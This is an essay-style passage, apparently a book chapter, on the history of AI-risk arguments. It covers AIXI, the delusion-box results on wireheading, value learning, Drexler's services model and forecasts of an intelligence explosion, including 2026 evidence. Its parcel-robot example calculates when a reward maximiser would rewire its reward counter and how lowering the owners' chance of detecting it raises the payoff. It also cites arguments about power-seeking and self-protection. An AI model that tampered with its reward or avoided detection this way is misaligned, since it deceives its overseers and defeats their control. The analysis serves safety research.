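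In a draft book chapter of 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He supported this with the story of a US Army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. (The story may be a legend, though the fault it describes is real.)

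Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using that kind of network. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that people can always appeal to a "different algorithm" that avoids the problem in some unspecified way. He thought only Marcus Hutter's AI proposal was rigorous enough to stop its author from dodging criticism like this. He would have used it as his example, but he didn't have room to explain it.

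The next day Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky meant that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. He wanted a general demonstration, or at least a strong example, and listed conditions for such an example. For instance, the machine should recognise human emotions as accurately as any person does, and should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing miserable people. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face.

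Yudkowsky's best answer, which Hibbard quoted in full on 15 June, was that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as people would wish. Suppose a machine learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It is then given 18 new items, including real smiles, molecular smileys, galaxies and tiny factories. The old labels don't logically exclude any of the 2^18, or 262,144, ways to divide these into two groups. The machine can detect every difference between a real smile and a molecular one and still label both "plus". Greater intelligence doesn't supply the missing information, which has to come from how the machine learns or from what people tell it.

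Hibbard replied that humans agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if their agreement was its reward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, writing that such a machine might be satisfied with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard could reasonably ask for a general argument, because a flaw in one learning method need not appear in all of them. But he had not named a method without the flaw, so he had no grounds for calling his own proposal safe. Later AI has tended to support him on recognition. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that training on human data seems, at least to some degree, to produce models that can reason with human abstractions. This ability doesn't establish what a machine will try to bring about.

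In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard wrote that the true error in his idea was that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He called the smiley-face argument moot. He referred readers to Hutter's book and a paper by Daniel Dewey for the general problem, so he seems to have changed his mind because of formal work rather than the smiley-face argument.

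### Every possible world at once

Two years later Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, presented this kind of work to computer scientists at large in the September 2014 issue of *Communications of the ACM* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) argued that engineers cannot use testing and formal verification to anticipate hazards, because these methods apply only to particular systems that already exist. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict the hazards of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical structure. Most of their examples descend from Hutter's model, AIXI.

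They compared AIXI to an ideal chess computer that plays perfectly by checking every possible sequence of moves. AIXI considers the consequences of every possible action in every world that a computer program could simulate. At each step it acts, receives an observation and a reward, and discards the programs that predicted something else. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole model in one line. For complete plans, instead of single actions, it amounts to giving each plan *p* the value

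*V*(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *R*(*p*, *q*)

and following the plan with the highest value. The sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced everything the agent has observed so far. The length of the program in bits is ℓ(*q*), and *R*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward the agent would collect in that world during the rest of its life. A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation. Shorter programs count for more, because simpler explanations are more likely to be right: if two programs fit the evidence and one is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight.

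Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an answer. Hutter called this the model's "major drawback" when he introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He also described a bounded version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, which takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per decision. With programs of up to 100 bits and one step for each, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to choose its first action.

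Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore set the original aside, because exploratory engineers study things that someone could build. They turned to variants for a world with finite information, which a computer can handle in principle, and wrote that the results they cited do not depend on infinite computation. Their claim holds for the reasoning, but not entirely for the papers. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, whose result they relied on most, did not assume that their agents were computable, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. A finite agent making the same comparison would reach the same decision, but it might never think of the option.

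Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI. One learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. Hutter thought this finally muted the criticism that his work was only theory. Muehlhauser and Hibbard were more cautious, noting that some experts did not expect approximating AIXI to lead to human-level AI. They valued AIXI because its definition was complete enough for people to prove things about it.

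### The robot and the counter

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which agents, if given a "delusion box", would use it. A delusion box is any device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and a counter above the conveyor belt gives it up to 1 unit of reward an hour. Sorting earns it 0.8 units an hour. The robot could also spend five hours, without reward, rewiring the counter so that it always gives 1 unit an hour. If the robot has 100 hours left to run, sorting will earn it 80 units and rewiring will earn it 95. An agent that maximises total reward will rewire the counter and sort nothing.

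The robot doesn't need to be confident that rewiring will work. If it fails, the robot has lost five hours and can still earn 76 by sorting for the other 95. With a probability *p* of success, rewiring is worth 95*p* + 76(1 − *p*), which exceeds 80 once *p* is above 4/19, or about 21%.

The owners might catch the robot and switch it off before it collects anything. If rewiring is otherwise sure to work, a 16% chance of being caught is enough to make honest sorting the better choice. But the robot gains from anything that makes detection less likely. Reducing the chance from 20% to 5% raises the value of rewiring from 76 to about 90. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the general argument that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to secure its reward.

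Ring and Orseau's own derivation has no rewiring cost and no owners. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and *r* the average reward it expects without using one, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because it pays 1 if it exists and perhaps nothing if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

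*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

For *r* = 0.8 the threshold is about 83%. It is below 100% for any *r* below 1, so enough evidence that the box exists will always change the agent's decision.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a fixed goal and for one that tries to predict its observations. The first can use the box to show itself observations of the goal being achieved, and the second can use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, because the box can only return what the agent put into it. Ring and Orseau had not proved all of these results rigorously, so they called them "statements" supported by "arguments". Muehlhauser and Hibbard left out that reservation and wrote that the two "showed" that some classes of agent behave like drug addicts.

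Hutter had guessed otherwise. In his 2012 survey he wrote that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, which he likened to taking drugs, because an early death would leave it little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. In their model the reward seeker can still reason and take in information. When they also let the world alter the agent's program, they argued that under reasonable conditions the reward seeker would behave exactly like an agent whose only task was to survive. The formal model is useful here because it shows that the two answers differ on whether hacking the reward damages the agent, as Hutter assumed, or leaves it unharmed, as Ring and Orseau's box does.

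### Three conditions and a learner

Hibbard proposed replacing the agent's reward signal with a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible outcome. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarise it, the agent can then avoid the problem if the function depends on its internal model of the world, the world is partly random, and the agent has some prior knowledge of it. If the parcel robot scores a plan by how many parcels its model predicts will be sorted, a plan that only rewires the counter scores zero.

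*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) works through two tiny examples. In one, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden on-off variable, which it has to infer from two variables it can see. The three variables follow a fixed cycle, except for a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The chance of no disturbance in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an agent that blocks its own view soon loses track of the cycle and has to keep observing if it is to keep scoring. If the cycle were perfectly regular, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe.

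Hibbard acknowledged that he had given examples but had not proved the result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that he was right to be cautious, because some utility functions based on the state of the world favour self-delusion. The robot's model also includes the counter. If its utility function rewards a high reading on the counter, the robot satisfies the wording of Hibbard's third condition but still tampers with the wires.

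The designer therefore has to identify the right thing in a model that the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard gave the example of a function that is 1 when "John Smith is healthy" and 0 otherwise. He assumed that the agent would have some way of matching such descriptions to parts of its model. He and Yudkowsky had argued over this problem in 2006, when the description was "a smiling person". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he added that errors in the agent's model cause errors in its utility function.

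In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argued that reward maximisers will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. An agent that depends on human users for its reward, for example, would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Dewey proposed instead a value learner, an agent that is uncertain which utility function it should maximise and treats its experience as evidence. It might begin 70% confident that people want parcels sorted by destination and 30% confident that they want them sorted by size. It would score each plan under both possibilities, weight the scores by those percentages and revise the percentages as it learned more. A plan to rewire the device that counts sorted parcels would score badly under both possibilities, because it would not sort any parcels.

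Dewey's agents can learn any goal "so long as we provide them with an idea of what constitutes evidence", and most of the difficulty is in specifying what counts as evidence. If a customer's thanks count, the agent may benefit from influencing what customers say. The 2016 paper also analyses this danger, in agents that shift the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

### Is the theory mature?

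Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that they were pushing Drexler's concept "a bit beyond" its original definition and that their models might never lead to useful designs. Some of the precedents they gave are better than others. They credited exploratory engineering with the creation of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, but that programme mostly funded Smalley's kind of research. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s is a closer match. He established limits on what mechanical computers can do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and those limits apply to every computer built since.

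The probability theory and algebra behind AIXI easily meet the rule that exploratory engineers use only mature theories. The premise that future AI will resemble this kind of agent is doubtful, and no proof can establish it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, report a "significant gap" between AIXI and the way developers build AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison slightly overstates how general AIXI is. The second law of thermodynamics limits every engine, whatever its design. AIXI likewise sets an upper limit on how well any agent can score on one particular measure of intelligence, but its incentive to tamper comes from its goal, and an equally intelligent agent could have a different goal.

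The results about agents also have almost none of the safety margin that Drexler's rules require, because a small change in assumptions can reverse them. The robot stops rewiring if its function refers to parcels and starts again if the function refers to the counter. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent which hijacks its reward may be unable to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect its own hardware. But when Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the world, they got an agent devoted to protecting itself.

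Even the claim that AIXI acts optimally depends on its starting beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" agent that begins almost certain that departing from some arbitrary routine will bring it zero reward for ever. It therefore never departs from the routine or discovers that it was wrong.

The models refute the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will understand what its makers meant and therefore do it. The reward maximiser is a counterexample, since it may understand its makers perfectly and still get more reward by rewiring the counter that records its reward. The result covers every agent that satisfies the assumptions and notices that it can do this, whatever algorithm it uses to plan. An engineer who replies that a different algorithm would behave better has to say which assumption it violates, as Yudkowsky wanted Hibbard to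 do in 2006.

*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* objects that when someone points out an easy solution to an AI disaster scenario, its defenders always change the scenario so that reinforcement learning controls the AI. This is a fair warning against applying the AIXI result too widely, since AIXI describes only agents that maximise an external reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one attempt to extend AIXI to other goals.

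It is also unclear whether the result covers AI that developers train by reinforcement learning. The agent in the formula calculates future reward and picks the plan that yields the most, whereas training uses reward to adjust a network, which may keep doing what was rewarded without representing reward at all. Researchers have since looked for reward-seeking in trained models directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes tampering with the measurement from exploiting a measurement that works as designed but captures the task badly. Researchers need to separate the two because better measures help with the second, while preventing the first requires keeping the reward signal out of the agent's control.

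### Services instead of an agent

Drexler, whose method Muehlhauser and Hibbard had borrowed, came to think that the agent was the wrong starting point. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that when people had no advanced AI to look at, they imagined rational agents with goals, an abstract version of the one intelligent system they knew, the human being. By 2018 they could look at real AI, which came out of research and development and performed particular tasks with limited time and resources. The Future of Humanity Institute published his full report in 2019.

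Eric Drexler argued that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, and that AI can take over more and more of them. AI would then improve faster and faster without any single machine trying to improve itself. The result would be what he called comprehensive AI services, including the service of developing new ones. Some would be agents, but "agents are not central, they are products".

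Drexler's best example was translation. A superb translator of chemistry books would need to know chemistry, history and a great deal about human motives. Yet the program takes in one string of characters, puts out another, and does nothing between jobs. He considered this a superintelligent system that is not an agent. Nothing in Ring and Orseau's paper applies to it, because it doesn't choose actions to increase a future score.

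Drexler also had an answer to the smiley faces. Developers will want programs that predict what people would think of a given event, if only for marketing. A planning AI could consult such a program and learn that nearly everyone would object to a galaxy full of smileys. This is close to Hibbard's appeal to human consensus, but Drexler kept the predictor separate from the planner, so the predictor gains nothing by changing people's minds. Someone still has to make sure that the planner uses the prediction.

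Audience members asked at what point a service with broader goals becomes an agent, and whether a system that combined general learning with general competence would be more competitive. Drexler agreed that many services, such as self-driving cars, are agents, but he expected them to have bounded tasks. He thought that even in war, leaders would not want to give up their power and would ask the AI for a choice of strategies. He also conceded that someone could release a reinforcement learner on the internet to make money without limits, and that this could go very badly.

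AIXI shows that an agent can be built from just two parts. One predicts what will follow from each action, and by Drexler's standard it is a service, much like the translator. The other searches through the possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a recipe in which planning and decision-making are added around a powerful predictor. They consider it an open question how far the software that now turns language models into agents follows the recipe. Drexler was right that superintelligence doesn't have to be an agent, but anyone who has the services can build an agent from them. A company or an army may do so because waiting for a person to choose among the options takes time.

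His bounded tasks offer some protection, as the parcel robot shows. Rewiring takes five hours and gains 0.2 units in each hour afterwards, so it is worthwhile only if the robot has more than 25 hours left to run. An owner who always gives it a day's work and then resets it removes the incentive to rewire. If a more capable robot can rewire the counter in one hour, the limit falls to five hours, and a day's work is long enough to restore the incentive.

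## Past growth, expert opinion and scored forecasts

The formal models describe what an agent would do, but not when anyone will build one or how quickly it would become more capable. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly that would happen on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They had discussed some of this on the Extropians mailing list ten years earlier, but this time they spent much of the debate on what counts as evidence. Hanson relied on past economic growth and how earlier innovations had spread, while Yudkowsky relied on how a machine might improve itself.

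### The record and the mechanism

People who predict from the details of their own case, which psychologists call the inside view, tend to be too optimistic. In 1994 the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need about 34 days and took about 56. Someone who took the outside view, ignoring the students' plans and asking how long earlier theses had taken, would probably have come closer.

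Hanson took an outside view of the whole human economy. He estimated that it doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson differed from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the growth to spread across many firms and countries that trade with and copy one another.

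Yudkowsky replied that the record did not include the event they were arguing about. Farming and industry had changed how people worked but left their brains much the same, whereas a machine that rewrote its own design would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Natural selection, which does not plan, had needed only a modest change in brains to get from an animal that uses sticks to one that builds rockets. Hanson instead thought humans had pulled ahead because they could copy one another's discoveries, so each generation began with more than the last.

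Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a real weakness in the other's method. Hanson's forecast depends on two earlier jumps. A different set of past events, such as the introduction of new kinds of software, would give a much less dramatic forecast, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the set. Yudkowsky had no case with a known answer to check his mechanism against, and Hanson held that an abstraction should work on familiar problems before anyone applies it to distant ones. Yudkowsky accepted part of this and claimed only a "weak inside view", which might support a conclusion such as "very fast" but could not give a date.

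Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a deep insight into intelligence, and Hanson expected the next jump to begin when engineers could scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Neither foresaw that companies would advance AI by training neural networks at enormous expense.

Hanson has done better than Yudkowsky so far on whether one project would leave the others behind. Brundage (2015) quotes a later version of Hanson's argument in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hanson wrote that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. Several companies were still competing for the lead in late 2026. However, Yudkowsky's mechanism would have its full effect only once an AI did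 most of the work of improving itself.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's book reduces the dispute to one line. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by how hard it is to improve, which he called recalcitrance:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so a simple model can set *O* equal to *I*. The result then depends only on how *R* changes as the system improves. If *I* starts at 1 and *R* at 10, with time in years, intelligence initially grows at a rate of a tenth a year.

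If *R* stays at 10, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every seven years. If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = 10*I*, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra ability, and intelligence rises by 0.1 every year. If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that *R* = 10/*I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/10. Its solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/10), which becomes infinite after ten years.

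| Time | *R* rises with *I* | *R* constant | *R* falls as *I* rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.100 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 years | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |

A real machine would reach some limit of energy, hardware or physics before it became infinitely intelligent, and the equation would stop applying. The first row is a bigger problem for planners, because the three curves differ by only about 1% after a year, and nobody can measure an AI's general ability that precisely.

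A small change in *R* can also make an enormous difference. Let *R* = 10 × *I*^*a*, where *a* describes how quickly difficulty rises. If *a* is 0.1, intelligence reaches 1,024 after a hundred years, but if *a* is −0.1, it becomes infinite at the same time. Nobody has measured *a*, and intelligence has no natural unit. Reporting the logarithm of a score instead of the score would turn exponential growth into a straight line, even though the machine was the same. (It would not remove the runaway, since the logarithm also becomes infinite after ten years.) Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore both accept Bostrom's formula, choose different curves for *R*, and each reach the conclusion he already held.

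Brundage also reports two doubts about the formula itself. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, questioned the effort term. If effort drives progress, technologies that receive more money should improve faster, but she found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding and later progress. If the relationship is weak, the crossover point matters less, because a machine that takes over its own improvement adds effort, and lack of effort may not have been what held progress back. Her evidence is suggestive at best. Funders may put more money into a field just as its problems get harder, which would hide a real effect. Money is also a rough measure of effort, since some of it only raises the salaries of people already working on the problem.

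Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" because complexity grows exponentially. He suggested that this might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. If the difficulty of increasing intelligence (recalcitrance) does grow exponentially with intelligence, then intelligence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time, even when the machine does all the work of improving itself. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

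### Dates that have passed

People who disagree about theory can still make dated forecasts that can be checked later. In 1995, Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians gave their best estimates of when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would eat asteroids and reproduce. Neither has happened by late 2026, so any estimate whose date has passed was wrong, and the later ones can't be judged yet. Until the event happens, a check can only expose forecasts that were too early, even if the later ones turn out to be further from the truth. A single best estimate also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was, so firm and hesitant predictions are scored the same way.

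Predictions about AI have the same problem. In 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the date when an AI would improve itself past human level, and that prediction has failed. The period Vinge predicted in 1993 does not end until 2030.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The experts' dates resembled both those of non-experts and those in older predictions that had already failed. For example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

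Armstrong and Sotala attributed the experts' poor performance to a lack of practice. People become good at a kind of judgement by making it often and soon finding out whether they were right, which nobody has been able to do when predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala showed that an expert's date for human-level AI carried little information, which is a reason for planners to allow for a wider range of dates, earlier as well as later. Failed forecasts don't show that human-level AI will always be twenty years away. Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985, but a twenty-year forecast made in 2010 points to 2030 and may still prove right.

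### Asking the researchers

Because a single expert may be eccentric, surveyors asked hundreds. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller received 170 replies from four groups, two of which they had recruited at conferences on AGI and the theory of AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and the median estimate that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of machines reaching that level was 75%. People who attend AGI conferences are more likely than most researchers to think that AGI is near.

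Grace and her colleagues later surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Each time, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the first survey, by about 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third. The date moved 13 years earlier in the single year between the last two surveys, during which ChatGPT came out.

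The wording of a question could change the forecast more than everything that happened in AI between the surveys. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked some of the respondents when machines could take over every *occupation*, instead of every task. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 given for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents also gave later dates when asked how likely the event was by a certain year than when asked in which year it would reach a certain probability. A planner who quotes 2047 without the question leaves out most of the uncertainty.

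In December 2024 a new survey in the series reached more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

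The researchers' other dates are not necessarily 28 years too late. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and other work may take much longer. But most people who wanted to dismiss early dates for superintelligence had treated the surveys as the sober alternative, and the surveys now look like a rough record of what researchers could imagine at the time.

### Forecasts that came due

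Short-range forecasts give a better test because people can check them while the forecaster still remembers the reasoning. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI specialists underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

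Some forecasts were far too low. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average, and AI reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show an especially fast takeoff, put the largest AI company's revenue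 at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Forecasters did better on other scorecards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They were about 13 percentage points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. They were forecasting over a much shorter period than the people who forecast the end of 2026, but most of their errors were also underestimates.

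The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. A reader can't tell whether this is good without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting the obvious.

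Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. His penalty is 0.93², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.25. One result proves little, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, but the average over many forecasts distinguishes good judgment from luck.

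Todd's misses partly share a cause. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend did last, so a forecaster who expected it to end would be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, while a single correct guess about the trend could make someone look skilled at forecasting all three.

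For the same reason, successful forecasting over a year or two is weaker evidence about superintelligence than it might seem. Suppose one forecaster thinks the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and another thinks every six. After one year their forecasts differ by a factor of two, which a noisy test might not detect. After five years they differ by a factor of 32. Benchmarks also become less able to measure improvement as systems approach the maximum score. A system that scores 94% on FrontierMath can gain only six more points, however much better it becomes, and a forecast of that score doesn't predict when a machine will outdo people at nearly everything.

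The scored forecasts show that expecting fast progress in AI is not always hype, at least in this period. Cautious forecasters were also right on an important point. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Hanson's outside view was about GDP, which has not begun its next jump.

### The acceleration of 2026

Some direct evidence on the question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about emerged in late 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is rough.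 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. Outsiders cannot check this very well because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

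If AI doubles the pace of AI research, and the better AI then speeds it up again, the third column of the table becomes plausible. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, what she called a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation doesn't apply if the pace doubles only once.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, that this speed-up may have happened only once. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that to AI writing code, because AI was not yet good enough at it. Progress at Anthropic did not roughly double in speed until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused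 a second doubling, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later.

This is a serious alternative, and future data can test it. OpenAI's progress stayed roughly steady at its new rate after 2024. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's should do the same, whereas a self-reinforcing process should keep speeding up. The argument also bears on Hanson's claim that innovations spread, because on nostalgebraist's account a major technique took about a year to have its full effect at a second company. That delay matters little while abilities double slowly. But at Hanson's fastest rate, one doubling every three weeks, a company with a year's lead would be 17 doublings ahead, a factor of more than 100,000.

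Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, split the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He came to see the first stage as much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models seemed to have yielded a great deal of extra labour. He changed his mind less about the second. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also speeds up. But a shortage of computers for experiments could still cap the pace at several times today's.

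The third stage is what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Davidson thought the evidence showed that progress was a bit easier than he had assumed. He also noted that anyone with nostalgebraist's kind of doubt, who denies that AI supplied the extra labour, must explain the faster progress some other way. Unless hiring or the growth of computing power for experiments also sped up, they must accept that research has become more productive. Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

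Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist published a second kind of data, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

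The size of the change depends partly on the fit. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but noted that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

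Even if the change is real, AI need not have caused it. A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary human research, along with computing power that the company had been unable to use well, would then have taken effect within a few months. The timing fits this account, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The commenter did not insist that the explanation was true, but thought any alternative should have to improve on it. If it is correct, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up. For comparison, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and METR judged that this loss had also fallen faster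 in 2026, though less clearly.

Loss is also an odd measure of intelligence. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable in those three years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell sharply, but Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many tests of ability showed no matching break. Three METR researchers suggested as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that affects scores on the indexes but not loss.

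Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even someone who had known the whole curve in January 2026 would have had no established way to infer from it that AI was about to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

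## Building first: the AGI developers' objection and the experiments since

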